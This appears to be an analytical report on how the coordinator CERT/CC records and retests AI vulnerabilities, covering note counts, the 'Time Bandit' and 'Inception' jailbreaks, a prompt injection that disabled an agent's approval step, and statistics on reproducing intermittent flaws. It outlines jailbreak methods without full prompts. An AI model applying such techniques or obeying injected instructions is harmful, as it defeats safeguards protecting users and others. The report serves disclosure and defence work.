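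CERT/CC has accepted at least one case in which applications let a model do more than its task requires, a flaw known as "excessive agency". On 24 November 2025 it published a note entitled "Lack of Sufficient Guardrails Lead to Excessive Agency (LLM08) in Some LLM Applications". The label LLM08 comes from a list of risks maintained by OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. A developer can limit what the model is able to do by removing a permission or adding a confirmation step, without changing the model.

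A confirmation step can have bugs of its own. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page for flaws in handling text sent to language models lists an example in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools. A person was supposed to approve Python code before an agent ran it, but a crafted prompt could make the agent turn off the approval request. Users could fix this by upgrading to version 0.8.5. This is a prompt injection with an ordinary software fix, because the approval step should have worked whatever the model did.

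Even with every permission and check in place, hidden instructions could make an agent write a review that calls dangerous code safe. The agent would only need to read the file and answer the programmer, which is its job. The remaining problem is the model's behaviour, which the framework's developer can do much less about.

### Counting the notes

CERT/CC's database doesn't mark which notes concern AI, so the count below selects them by title. It covers notes published from February 2023 to 1 October 2026 whose titles name an AI model or a product whose main purpose is to build, run or use AI models, or refer to such products in general. The classes follow the test of replacing the model with a program that returns fixed text. Most classifications rely on the title alone, so some are tentative.

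| Class | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Total | Subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional bug | 0 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 11 | Keras, PyTorch Lightning, Langchaingo, The Librarian, SGLang (three notes), Hugging Face Transformers, ExLlamaV3, MLflow, Kotaemon |
| Mixed | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | PandasAI, applications with excessive agency, MS-Agent, Sentry Seer |
| Model behaviour | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | ChatGPT-4o, several chatbots |

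These totals are minimums because the count omits 13 March to 10 June 2026, parts of the second half of 2024, and about a month from 10 October 2025. At least one note from the March to June 2026 gap would qualify. It concerns CrewAI, another agent framework, and *CrewAI Framework Multiple Vulnerabilities Summary* (2026) lists four CVE identifiers for flaws, including some that allow running code and reading files.

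Five of the 11 conventional notes concern data that can run code when a program loads it. They are the notes on Keras, PyTorch Lightning and MLflow, and two of the three on SGLang, which is software for running language models. Keras, a library for building neural networks, lets developers put their own Python functions inside a model. Some model files therefore contain code by design, so a user can't simply reject every file that contains code.

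Other notes describe familiar software faults. CERT/CC lists missing authorisation checks in Kotaemon, a tool for asking questions about documents, and insufficient bounds checking in ExLlamaV3, which runs language models on graphics processors. According to the title of its note on Hugging Face Transformers, the library writes remote code to disk before checking for consent.

Two classifications are especially uncertain. The title of the note on The Librarian, an AI assistant, describes an unsecured interface, which suggests a conventional bug. But PointGuard AI's *The Librarian AI Vulnerability* indicates that an attacker has to interact with the AI tool, so the flaw could be mixed. The title of the note on Seer, an AI debugging tool from the software company Sentry, mentions attacker-controlled input running in a privileged environment, which could describe either a prompt injection or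 an ordinary bug.

The rule also excludes three borderline notes, all of which describe conventional bugs. LeftoverLocals concerns general-purpose chips. A note from April 2024 describes unsafe loading in R, a programming language for statistics. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability in expr-eval JavaScript library can lead to arbitrary code execution* (2025) concerns a library that some AI applications use to calculate mathematical expressions. A rule that included every component used in AI applications would also include a lot of ordinary software.

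Of the 17 flaws on CERT/CC's list, at least three have CVE identifiers, those in PandasAI, MS-Agent and The Librarian. Vendors changed their products in at least two cases. SinaptikAI added security settings, and vendors altered their chatbots after a note that covered several services. The list gives only titles, so these counts come from individual records, and the true figures are probably higher.

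The cases with fuller records don't suggest that conventional bugs always get identifiers and fixes more readily than model flaws. CERT/CC listed neither an identifier nor a patch for the PyTorch Lightning flaw, the clearest software bug among them. PandasAI got both an identifier and new security settings, although its flaw depended partly on a model. Whether the vendor responds may matter as much as the kind of flaw.

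### Are most AI vulnerabilities ordinary bugs?

CERT/CC's notes broadly support the CVE working group's view that most issues arise in applications built on models. Conventional bugs account for 11 of the 17 notes, or 65%. The share rises to 88% if the mixed cases also count as conventional bugs because developers can reduce the harm by changing code.

Other ways of counting change the figure without reversing the result:

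- Including the three borderline notes gives 14 of 20, or 70%.
- Treating the three SGLang notes as one gives 9 of 15, or 60%.
- Counting flaws instead of notes gives at least 20 conventional flaws out of 27, or 74%, because the PyTorch Lightning note covers five and CERT/CC's July 2026 note on SGLang covers six.

Counting affected products could give a very different answer. A single note on model behaviour, such as the 2020 note on gradient descent or the 2025 note on several chatbots, can cover far more products than a note on one open-source library.

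The count also reflects who reports flaws to CERT/CC. Security specialists who already knew how coordinated disclosure worked found the flaws in PyTorch Lightning, PandasAI and graphics processors. Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers know less about CERT/CC. People who find jailbreaks can also report them directly to the large AI companies. A small open-source project may have no reporting channel of its own, so its bugs are more likely to reach a coordinator.

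CERT/CC's decisions narrow the sample further, since its database includes the notes it published but not the reports it declined. For example, CERT/CC might decline a report of a jailbreak that affects only one company with its own security team, because a coordinator would add little.

Different reporting rates could produce the same count even if the two kinds of flaw were equally common. Suppose people find 100 conventional bugs and 100 model-behaviour flaws, but report 22 of the bugs and only four of the behaviour flaws to CERT/CC. If CERT/CC publishes notes on half of the reports of each kind, there will be 11 notes on conventional bugs and two on model behaviour, as in the count. The real reporting rates are unknown, so the notes can't show which kind is more common overall.

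Another reason for caution is that both notes on model behaviour appeared between January and April 2025, and none of the ten AI notes counted for 2026 is about model behaviour. People probably did not stop finding jailbreaks, since developers still run channels for reporting them. More likely, finders sent their reports elsewhere or CERT/CC chose not to publish them.

Notes about AI products have become a regular part of CERT/CC's work. Five of the 17 notes it published in September 2026 concerned AI software. Four of those five appear to describe conventional bugs, which its analysts could assess with the skills they use for other software. A response team can therefore reasonably plan its work on the assumption that most AI vulnerabilities are ordinary bugs, but a company would be wrong to stop testing its model's behaviour on that basis.

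## Can a coordinator reproduce a flaw that appears only some of the time?

A coordinator can often confirm such a flaw in a few tries, but confirming that a vendor has fixed it takes many more. CERT/CC faced both problems with "Time Bandit", a jailbreak described in the earlier of its two 2025 notes on model behaviour, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions*. The user sets a conversation with OpenAI's chatbot in a past period, then gradually moves to forbidden subjects, such as making weapons.

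### The Time Bandit case

David Kuszmar, an independent researcher, found the Time Bandit jailbreak in November 2024. Digitpatrox's *Time Bandit ChatGPT jailbreak bypasses safeguards on sensitive topics*, a repost of an article from the news site BleepingComputer, recounts that he couldn't reach anyone at OpenAI and thought the material too sensitive to send to Bugcrowd. He also contacted CISA and the FBI but got no help. Although CISA was sponsoring VINCE at the time, BleepingComputer eventually pointed him to it.

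CERT/CC notified OpenAI of the jailbreak on 16 December 2024 and published its note 45 days later, on 30 January 2025. Its analysts had reproduced the jailbreak. ChatGPT deleted their prompt and displayed a warning that it violated usage policies, but then answered it anyway. They got this result "several times in a row", and had more success with historical periods in the 1800s and 1900s. Asking directly worked without logging in, while using ChatGPT's search feature required an account.

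A run of successes is fairly good evidence that a jailbreak works often. If "several" means three, with no failures in between, a jailbreak that worked 37% of the time would produce such a run only about 5% of the time, so the true rate was probably higher. But CERT/CC doesn't say how many trials it ran or how many failed. UZCERT's *ChatGPT-4o Vulnerability "Time Bandit"* told readers in Uzbekistan that the flaw "can be repeatedly reproduced", which they could easily take to mean that it works every time.

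CERT/CC also wrote that OpenAI "has mitigated this vulnerability", but it did not describe a retest. The OpenAI spokesperson it quoted said that the company was constantly working to make its models safer and more robust, but did not say that this jailbreak had stopped working. OpenAI's official status in the note is "Unknown".

The jailbreak still worked for BleepingComputer on the morning of publication, according to SC Media's *ChatGPT jailbreak method uses virtual time travel to breach forbidden topics*. ChatGPT removed the prompts and kept answering, as it had in CERT/CC's tests. OpenAI told BleepingComputer that it was still making improvements but couldn't commit to a date for a full fix. heise online's *ChatGPT* adds that the jailbreak needed a few extra tricks by then. "Mitigated" was therefore accurate only if it meant the jailbreak had become somewhat harder to use.

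### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, each token being a word or part of a word. It gives every possible next token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the usual formula:

P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

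Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum covers all the tokens, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. Suppose a reply can begin in only two ways, with a refusal or with an answer, and the refusal's score is higher by 2. The model then starts to answer 2% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 12% at 1, and 27% at 2. Two testers who send the same prompt at different temperatures could disagree in good faith about whether the jailbreak works.

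At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most likely token, but *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that replies can still vary. The company's main explanation, quoted by Willison, is that the load on the server changes. A server handles several people's requests together in a batch, and the batch size can affect the order of the calculations. Because computers round their results, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total.

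*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these rounding differences hardly affect tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but significantly affect those between 0.2 and 0.8. Long replies also vary more than short ones, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Time Bandit needs a whole conversation, and each reply becomes part of the next input, so an analyst who replays the reporter's prompts may be having a different conversation by the third message.

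*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often chance changes whether a model refuses a harmful request. Larsen sent 876 such requests, without any jailbreak, to four open models, using 20 combinations of temperature and random seed (the number that starts the random choices). Another model labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one label. Even at a temperature of 0, 5% to 12% did, partly because the grading was inconsistent. Labels varied most for requests for copyrighted text and least for requests about self-harm.

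The four models are small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to ChatGPT. Larsen recommends only one to ten samples per request for most purposes, but his aim is to find the model's usual response. If a model refuses a request 19 times out of 20, a single test has a 95% chance of getting the usual refusal and missing the failure.

### Changes to the service

A company can also change a hosted model between the reporter's test and the coordinator's. Chauvin and colleagues looked for such changes by sending the letter "x" every hour to 189 online model services from 10 providers. They recorded the probabilities of the first token in each reply and checked whether the averages had shifted. They found 37 suspected changes in a little over four months. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, replied that they couldn't share details, and two others didn't reply.

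None of the suspected changes involved the 19 services that OpenAI itself provided. This is mildly reassuring for anyone testing OpenAI's models through its developer interface, where customers can choose a dated version, but it doesn't cover the ChatGPT app, which CERT/CC tested. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and the researchers had no confirmed list of changes to check their results against.

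One often-cited example of a silent change is doubtful. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, "without any version change". Chauvin and colleagues point out that the original study compared two explicitly different versions. The example still matters to coordinators, because a report that named only "GPT-4" could have referred to either version.

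A chatbot's behaviour can change even when its model stays the same, because the model's input includes the developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which Grok users on the social network X got a version with a modified system prompt.

The tester's account can affect the input too. Tenable's *HackedGPT* describes how ChatGPT's memory feature, which is on by default, adds details from earlier conversations to the system prompt. A researcher who has spent weeks discussing jailbreaks with ChatGPT may therefore get different replies than an analyst with a new account would. Testing without logging in should avoid this, but exploiting Time Bandit through search required an account.

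Filters outside the model make the result harder to describe. The deleted prompts suggest that one part of ChatGPT flagged the prompt while another kept answering it. An analyst would count the attack as blocked after recording only the policy warning, or as successful after recording only the answer. A better record would list separately whether the service removed the prompt, whether the model answered, and whether the answer stayed on screen.

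### What counts as a success?

To test a jailbreak, someone has to judge the model's reply, and studies of automated grading show how much these judgements can differ. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight kinds of jailbreak on three open models with 50 harmful requests. One kind translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded 96.0% of the time when every reply without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, but the figure was 2.7% when a second model graded whether the replies were specific and convincing.

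The main reason is that 31 of the 50 final replies Nguyen and colleagues reviewed from one model just translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

The second grader used instructions from StrongREJECT, a published test of jailbreaks, which combine three judgements into one score:

score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

- r is 1 if the reply is a refusal and 0 if it isn't.
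- s is how specific the reply is, from 1 to 5.
- c is how convincing it is, also from 1 to 5.

Nguyen and colleagues counted a score above 0.5 as a success. A reply rated 4 on both scales scores 0.75 and passes, while one rated 3 on both scores exactly 0.5 and fails. This rule is better than looking for refusal phrases, but it measures whether a reply is convincing rather than true. A detailed recipe the model made up could get the highest possible score. A coordinator might need a chemist or a weapons expert to tell whether the recipe would work, and asking one could mean circulating dangerous material.

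Vendors can use uncertainty about whether a model's output is real to dispute a report, as DeepSeek did when it called supposedly leaked parameters hallucinations. A coordinator can answer only if it decided before testing what would count as a success. For example, an invented weapon recipe violates a policy that the chatbot must refuse to discuss making a weapon, but it may be harmless if the policy only forbids providing real help.

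The success rate also depends on how the analyst counts partial answers. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts "partially successful" jailbreaks as successes, whereas Larsen puts partial answers in a separate category. If 20 trials produce four full answers and six partial ones, the success rate is 50% under the first rule and 20% under the second.

Automated graders also make mistakes, whatever the rule. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared several graders with human judgements of 596 replies. Three general chat models, used as graders, found between 6% and 65% of the replies that people had judged harmful. A purpose-built classifier found 97%, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was harmless. Adding one refusal sentence before a harmful reply changed the chat models' verdicts between 39% and 88% of the time. This weakness is especially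 relevant to Time Bandit, where a policy warning came with a forbidden answer.

### How many tries are enough?

The following figures are an illustration, not measurements of Time Bandit. Suppose a jailbreak succeeds with probability p on each try and the tries are independent. The probability of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a flaw appears in 20% of attempts, an analyst who tries five times has a 67% chance of seeing it at least once. The other 33% of the time, a valid report will look false. The analyst needs 14 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing the flaw.

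| True success rate | Chance of seeing the flaw in 5 tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 97% | 5 |
| 20% | 67% | 14 |
| 5% | 23% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |

By the same formula, a short run of failures proves little. If 20 tries all fail, the true success rate could still be about 14%, because a jailbreak with that rate would fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the analyst needs 299 straight failures, or 473 tries if the test allows one success.

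A smaller retest can still show that something has changed, provided that someone measured the success rate beforehand. If a jailbreak used to work 20% of the time, the probability of 20 straight failures without any change is about 1%. If it used to work only 5% of the time, that probability is 36%, so the retest would show almost nothing. CERT/CC published no rate for Time Bandit, so later testers have no baseline. SecurityWeek treated its failure to reproduce some other ChatGPT-4o jailbreaks as a sign that OpenAI had patched them, which may be right, but the failure is weak evidence without a count of tries or an earlier success rate.

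Even rare grading mistakes can make a large test unreliable. Suppose OpenAI had removed a jailbreak completely, but an automated grader wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies. The chance of seeing no false alarms in 299 trials would be 5%. The coordinator would have to read the flagged replies, which is manageable because there would be about three on average.

Missed successes are harder to correct because nobody has a reason to read those replies. Detecting a 1% success rate with 95% probability would take 299 tries with a grader that catches every harmful reply, 460 with one that catches 65% of them, and almost 5,000 with one that catches 6%.

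The assumption that every try has the same chance of success may also be wrong. Ten prompts with an average success rate of 20% might each work 20% of the time, or two might always work and the other eight never. An analyst who picks one prompt at random and tries it 14 times would have a 96% chance of seeing the flaw at least once in the first case, but only a 20% chance in the second. Trying several prompts is therefore better than repeating one.

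Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reported this kind of variation in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They tested two versions of Meta's Llama 2 on 100 harmful requests, with 49 tries per request at each of 49 combinations of settings. The average success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But raising the temperature gave more of the requests a small chance of success, so many more succeeded at least once in 49 tries.

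A coordinator can also test a fix better with several prompts, since the vendor may have blocked only the wording in the report. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested three versions of one attack on a small open model, Mistral-7B. The best version got unsafe replies to 69% of the requests, and at least one of the three worked on 88%. A coordinator who retested only the best version would miss some requests for which the others could still get unsafe replies.

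### What a report should record

A sound report would give enough detail for someone else to repeat the test and compare results. CERT/CC's public note on Time Bandit includes some of that detail.

| What to record | Why it matters | What CERT/CC published |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model version | Two versions can share a name | "ChatGPT-4o", with no dated version |
| Date of each test | The service may change between tests | Dates of notification and publication only |
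| Settings | Temperature, memory, search and login can affect the reply | Whether each route needed a login |
| Full transcript | Earlier messages affect later replies | A general description |
| Number of trials, including failures | It gives a success rate | "Several times in a row" |
| Grading rule | People may disagree about which replies count | None |

CERT/CC's analysts may have kept records that they didn't publish. They may have shared transcripts with OpenAI in VINCE, and publishing those would have helped people copy the jailbreak. There is less reason to leave out the dates, the number of trials and the success rate, which would help security teams a lot without helping attackers much.

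CERT/CC's publishing format doesn't encourage this detail. In July 2026, CERT/CC reissued the machine-readable version of the note with an empty product list, although it warns that its advisories mainly identify vendors rather than specific products. The reissued version repeats the 2025 text, including the claim of mitigation, with no new test. A reader could take that text as current, even though a year and a half of changes to the service could have fixed the flaw or reintroduced it.

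Reporters could supply most of the details without new tools. CERT/CC's form allows a 10 MB attachment, which could hold 299 text transcripts of about 5,000 words each. The form would work better with a field for the number of tries, including those that failed to trigger the flaw.

OpenAI has set clearer rules for some of its own tests. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for one jailbreak prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. The prompt had to work from a clean chat, which removes the effect of earlier messages, and "without prompting moderation". If CERT/CC had applied the moderation condition to Time Bandit, its successful tests would apparently have counted as failures, because ChatGPT flagged the prompts. That condition would be wrong for a coordinator, since the user still got the answer.

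### One success is enough for an attacker

An attacker can use an unreliable jailbreak by trying it repeatedly. A jailbreak that works 20% of the time takes five tries on average, and one that works 1% of the time takes 100. The average attack on a language model takes 42 seconds, according to a report by the company Pillar Security cited by SC Media. At that speed, 100 tries would take 70 minutes, which would not deter a determined attacker.

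Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to a version of Llama 2, 100 times each, without a jailbreak. Under the stricter grading rule, half of the requests got at least one harmful reply. A coordinator who tested each request only once could have missed many of these failures.

A transcript of one genuine, well-documented success shows that the safeguard can fail. That is a good reason to accept the report, even if the coordinator's own five tries failed. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly distinguish between using a test as an "existence proof" and using it as a measurement.

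The success rate matters even though a patient attacker can keep trying until a jailbreak works. Few vendors can promise that a model will never produce a forbidden answer, so a coordinator that required zero successes might never be able to call a jailbreak mitigated. Cutting the rate from 20% to 1% forces an attacker to make about 20 times as many attempts, during which the vendor may notice and suspend the account. Users also need to know whether a mitigation has lowered the rate that much or only blocked one phrase.

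An attack that works only some of the time can still do harm if the attacker tries it on many people. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced rewards for reports of safety problems, including prompt injections that make a person's AI agent leak private information or do something harmful. The attack must work at least 50% of the time to qualify. But an injection that worked only 10% of the time would still affect about 100 people if an attacker sent it to 1,000.

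A threshold of 50% is reasonable for deciding which reports earn money, because OpenAI's staff must be able to confirm them, but it would be too high for deciding which flaws are dangerous. It is also hard to apply accurately with few trials, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify a number. If staff ran ten trials and required five successes, an attack with a true success rate of 40% would pass 37% of the time, and one with a rate of 60% would fail 17% of the time.

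The same programme excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes for particular harms. Someone who finds a jailbreak like Time Bandit may therefore have reason to report it to CERT/CC, which would then have to test it.

### What only the vendor can see

CERT/CC could run 299 trials on ChatGPT without OpenAI's help, though that many might trigger limits on the account. It could not be sure that all the trials had reached the same version of the service, and it could not see the system prompt, the temperature, or which filter had deleted a message. BleepingComputer acknowledged this problem when its retest succeeded, noting that OpenAI might have added other mitigations it didn't know about.

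OpenAI could test the fix far more precisely than an outsider could. It could keep copies of the service from before and after the change, run the same conversations on both, and turn each filter on and off to see which one made the difference. It could also search its logs to see whether anyone had used the jailbreak, which outsiders can't learn through testing.

A vendor that tests its own fix has an interest in reporting that it worked. A coordinator could reduce this problem by choosing the prompts and the grading rule itself, asking the vendor to run the trials on a fixed version, and reading a sample of the transcripts. The vendor would have to agree, because CERT/CC has no power to demand access.

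Outsiders can check for some changes to a model themselves. Hourly checks of one model with the method that Chauvin and colleagues used cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. A coordinator could run the method before and after a set of trials, and avoid combining the results if the model seemed to have changed in between. But only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned the probabilities that the method needs. It would be simpler if providers documented their changes, as *You've Changed* (2025) recommends.

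Without that help, CERT/CC can still report what it knows. For Time Bandit, it could have given the dates of its tests and how many attempts succeeded and failed, attributed the claim of mitigation to OpenAI if that was its source, and said whether it had tried the jailbreak again.

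## What happens when one jailbreak works on several companies' models?

CERT/CC has to contact each company, and each company has to change its own service. On 25 April 2025, CERT/CC published a note on two jailbreaks that worked with almost the same wording on up to eight chatbots. Both put a forbidden request into a context where the model no longer refuses it. David Kuszmar, who had also found the earlier Time Bandit jailbreak, reported one and named it "Inception". Jacob Liddle reported the other.

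According to CERT/CC, Inception worked on OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, X's Grok, Meta AI, and the chatbots of DeepSeek and Mistral AI. Liddle's jailbreak worked on all of these except Meta AI. CERT/CC doesn't say who tested each service or how many attempts succeeded, so readers can't tell from the list whether a service was jailbroken once or on every attempt.

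### Seven companies, three dates

The note's vendor table shows when CERT/CC told each company and what the company said in public.

| Company | Notified | Days before publication | Status for Inception | Status for Liddle's jailbreak | Statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Not affected | Unknown | 27 March |
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | Unknown | Unknown | None |
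| Meta | 18 March | 38 | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| X | 8 April | 17 | Unknown | Unknown | None |

Five companies got slightly more than the usual 45 days before publication. If CERT/CC had given X 45 days as well, it would have published on 23 May, 78 days after it contacted the first five. CERT/CC doesn't explain why it contacted Meta and X later. It may have learned only in March and April that the jailbreaks worked on Meta AI and Grok, or it may have had trouble finding the right contact.

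The table lists one notification date per company, although there were two jailbreaks from two reporters, so a company may have heard about one of them later than that date.

Microsoft isn't in the table. It built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models, so CERT/CC may have expected OpenAI to deal with both products. But Microsoft adds its own instructions and filters to Copilot, and OpenAI couldn't check those. Someone may have told Microsoft privately, but the note contains no record of it.

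DeepSeek is listed as "Not affected", but it didn't claim in its statement that Inception failed on its chatbot. The status seems to reflect DeepSeek's view that Inception was only a traditional jailbreak, and the company promised to keep improving its model's protection. Most of the statement disputes whether some "internal parameters" and a system prompt in the reporter's example were real. CERT/CC's published description doesn't mention such a leak, so readers of the note can't see the claim DeepSeek was answering.

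The machine-readable version of the note is more misleading. CERT/CC allows only two statuses in that format, affected and not affected, so the six companies marked "Unknown" are left out. The only company left is DeepSeek, which is listed as "not affected" even though the heading names it among the services with the flaw. The entry for Liddle's jailbreak lists no company. A security team whose software reads only the status fields would conclude that the jailbreaks affect no one.

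Four days later, The Hacker News named the other seven services in its report but left out DeepSeek, possibly because of that label.

### Did the companies fix anything?

Under "Solution", CERT/CC wrote that "various affected vendors" had provided statements and altered their services. The only statement on the page comes from the one company the table marks as not affected. CERT/CC doesn't say which companies changed their services, when they did so, or whether anyone tested the changes.

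Both parts of the note could still be accurate if companies replied in private. Christopher Cullen, the CERT/CC analyst who wrote this note, also wrote the January 2026 note on The Librarian, an AI assistant. The vendor's status there is also "Unknown", yet Cullen quotes the vendor and describes how it changed its web-retrieval tool. OpenAI's status in the Time Bandit note is "Unknown" too, although the note quotes the company's spokesperson. "Unknown" can therefore mean simply that a company didn't fill in its entry.

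Private replies don't help customers much, however. A business that relied on Gemini in April 2025 couldn't tell from the note whether Google had done anything, so it would have had to ask Google or try the jailbreaks itself.

CERT/CC last revised the note on 29 April 2025, and the vendor entries all date from 25 April. CERT/CC's list shows that it updated other notes from the same months as late as February 2026. The claim about altered services therefore applies to the chatbots of spring 2025, and the companies have since released newer models.

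Checking the fixes thoroughly would have taken 4,485 trials. A tester would have had to try Inception on eight services and Liddle's jailbreak on seven, and each of those 15 combinations needs 299 tries to show that the success rate is below 1%.

### Why the same words work on different models

Nobody outside the companies can fully explain why these two jailbreaks transferred, because the training data and methods are mostly secret. But the models have a lot in common. Developers first train a language model to predict text from huge collections, which overlap because much of the text comes from the public web. They then train the model to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones.

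Business Standard's *Explained* describes a jailbreak as an attempt to exploit the gap between those two aims. If most of the refusal training uses fairly direct requests, a model may not recognise the same request in an unusual setting and may treat it as fiction or analysis, which it has learned to help with. Companies that train their models in similar ways are likely to leave similar gaps. Some developers also train on the output of other companies' models, which could pass on the way those models answer and refuse requests.

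The stop-sign classifier from CERT/CC's 2020 case shows how an attack can transfer without any shared code. Suppose another company trains its own classifier on similar photographs. Both classifiers have 1,000 weights of 0.01 or −0.01, and 800 of the weights in the second have the same sign as the matching weights in the original.

An attacker who has seen only the original classifier changes each number by 0.05, which lowers that classifier's score by 0.5. In the other classifier, 800 of the changes lower the score and 200 raise it, so the score falls by (800 − 200) × 0.0005 = 0.3, which is less than the margin of 0.4. If the attacker changes each number by 0.07 instead, the score falls by 0.42 and the label flips. If the two sets of weights had nothing in common, about half the changes would raise the other classifier's score and half would lower it, so they would mostly cancel out.

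The comparison is less exact for a jailbreak in ordinary language, because the attacker writes it by trial and error rather than calculating it from the weights. But it can also transfer because separately trained models have learned to respond in similar ways.

### How common is transfer?

Recent findings cited as evidence that jailbreaks transfer between models measure different things. The most direct evidence is a record of one jailbreak working on several models. 0DIN (2026), a bug bounty programme for AI models, lists one that worked on 13 models from seven companies, including Alibaba, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The finder disclosed it in July 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5, but the list includes GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, so someone must have tested it again later and found that it still worked. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, has a record of another jailbreak that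 covers models from at least six companies.

A style of attack can also work on several models even when its exact wording changes. The security company Aviatrix summarises research from late 2025 that tried one way of rewording requests on 25 models. In many cases, it succeeded more than 60% of the time.

Cisco tested more broadly whether an attacker who adapts to each model's replies can eventually succeed. Its researchers evaluated 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Geller's *Leading AI models are more vulnerable to malicious prompts than vendors claim* reports that attacks using a single message succeeded between 2% and 65% of the time, depending on the model, and attacks over several messages between 8% and 88%. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco's researchers got information about biological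 weapons from major chatbots within five turns. ITPro's *Some of the most popular open weight AI models show ‘profound susceptibility’* describes an earlier Cisco study of models that anyone can download, in which attacks over several messages succeeded against the models of all seven companies.

Every tested model had a weakness of this kind. But the attacker could adjust to each model, so these results don't show that one prompt works on all of them.

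The term "universal jailbreak" causes further confusion. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, use it for a jailbreak that works on many kinds of harmful request, even if it works on only one model. They report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of these jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques.

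The same evidence shows that models differ a great deal. A company whose model fails 8% of the time has done much better than one whose model fails 88%. CERT/CC's note also leaves Meta AI off the list for Liddle's jailbreak. CERT/CC's phrase "systemic weakness" fairly describes how widespread the problem is, but it doesn't mean that every company is equally exposed or that none can improve.

### No common part to patch

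The chatbots in CERT/CC's note don't share a library that one developer could fix for everyone. In the classifier example, even if the original developer replaced all 1,000 weights, the other company's product would remain just as easy to fool.

Each company has to find its own fix, such as further training, a filter or different standing instructions. It can't simply install a competitor's fix, because training changes one model's parameters and a filter may depend on the rest of the service. A fix may also stop working on the company's next model, whereas a corrected line of code usually stays in later versions of a program.

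Companies can share what they know about jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an agreement under which members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can exchange such information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much its members use the agreement.

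A coordinator can help in the same way, by giving every company the working examples at once and telling each one what the others have tried. CERT/CC hasn't said publicly whether the seven companies discussed the case with each other in VINCE.

### Low severity, but on eight services

CERT/CC wrote that the jailbreaks were "of low severity on their own" but that their systemic nature raised the risk of an attack. "Low" was a verbal judgement, as CERT/CC's data record for the note contains no CVSS score or CVE identifier. A score would have been awkward to assign because CVSS measures damage to the affected system. When a chatbot explains how to make a weapon, its own system is unharmed, and the possible victims may never have used the chatbot.

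A jailbreak may not be more dangerous because it works on more chatbots, since someone who has already got instructions from one gains little by getting the same ones from seven others.

The number of services matters more to defenders. If seven companies block a jailbreak and the eighth doesn't, an attacker can switch to the eighth, so the first seven fixes may prevent very little harm. If each company independently had a 90% chance of blocking the jailbreak, there would be only a 43% chance that all eight would block it. An attacker can also use the same prompt elsewhere after one company suspends their account. This is the best argument for involving a coordinator, since no single company can solve the problem by fixing its own product.

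CERT/CC also pointed out that attackers could use these services as a proxy to hide what they are doing. Anyone monitoring an office network, for example, would see only a visit to a popular chatbot. This would help an attacker, but it would take only one vulnerable chatbot.

A jailbreak's severity also depends on what the model knows and can do. The Center for Internet Security's *CIS Report Warns* (2026) describes tests in which all three chatbots tested gave detailed guidance on planning physical attacks. It adds that much of the information was already public, although the chatbots made it quicker to find and easier to use. That supports a fairly low severity rating for text that a determined person could get elsewhere.

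Barton-Cooper and Gleave give more worrying examples from 2026. They cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to use jailbreaks, and say an alleged jailbreak for cyberattacks led the US government to shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its launch. CERT/CC's judgement was about the chatbots of April 2025 and may not hold for a model that can carry out an intrusion or operate other software.

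There was no common scale for such judgements in 2025, and only a partial one exists now. 0DIN rated the jailbreak on its 13 models "Low". The jailbreak in AVID's database has a 0DIN score of "Significant Risk", but that score measures social impact, so the two ratings can't be compared directly. Anthropic has published a severity framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and Business Standard reports that the Frontier Model Forum has released the first version of one. Both deal with cybersecurity, so neither would determine how serious it is when a chatbot gives advice about drugs or weapons, two of the subjects in CERT/CC's note.

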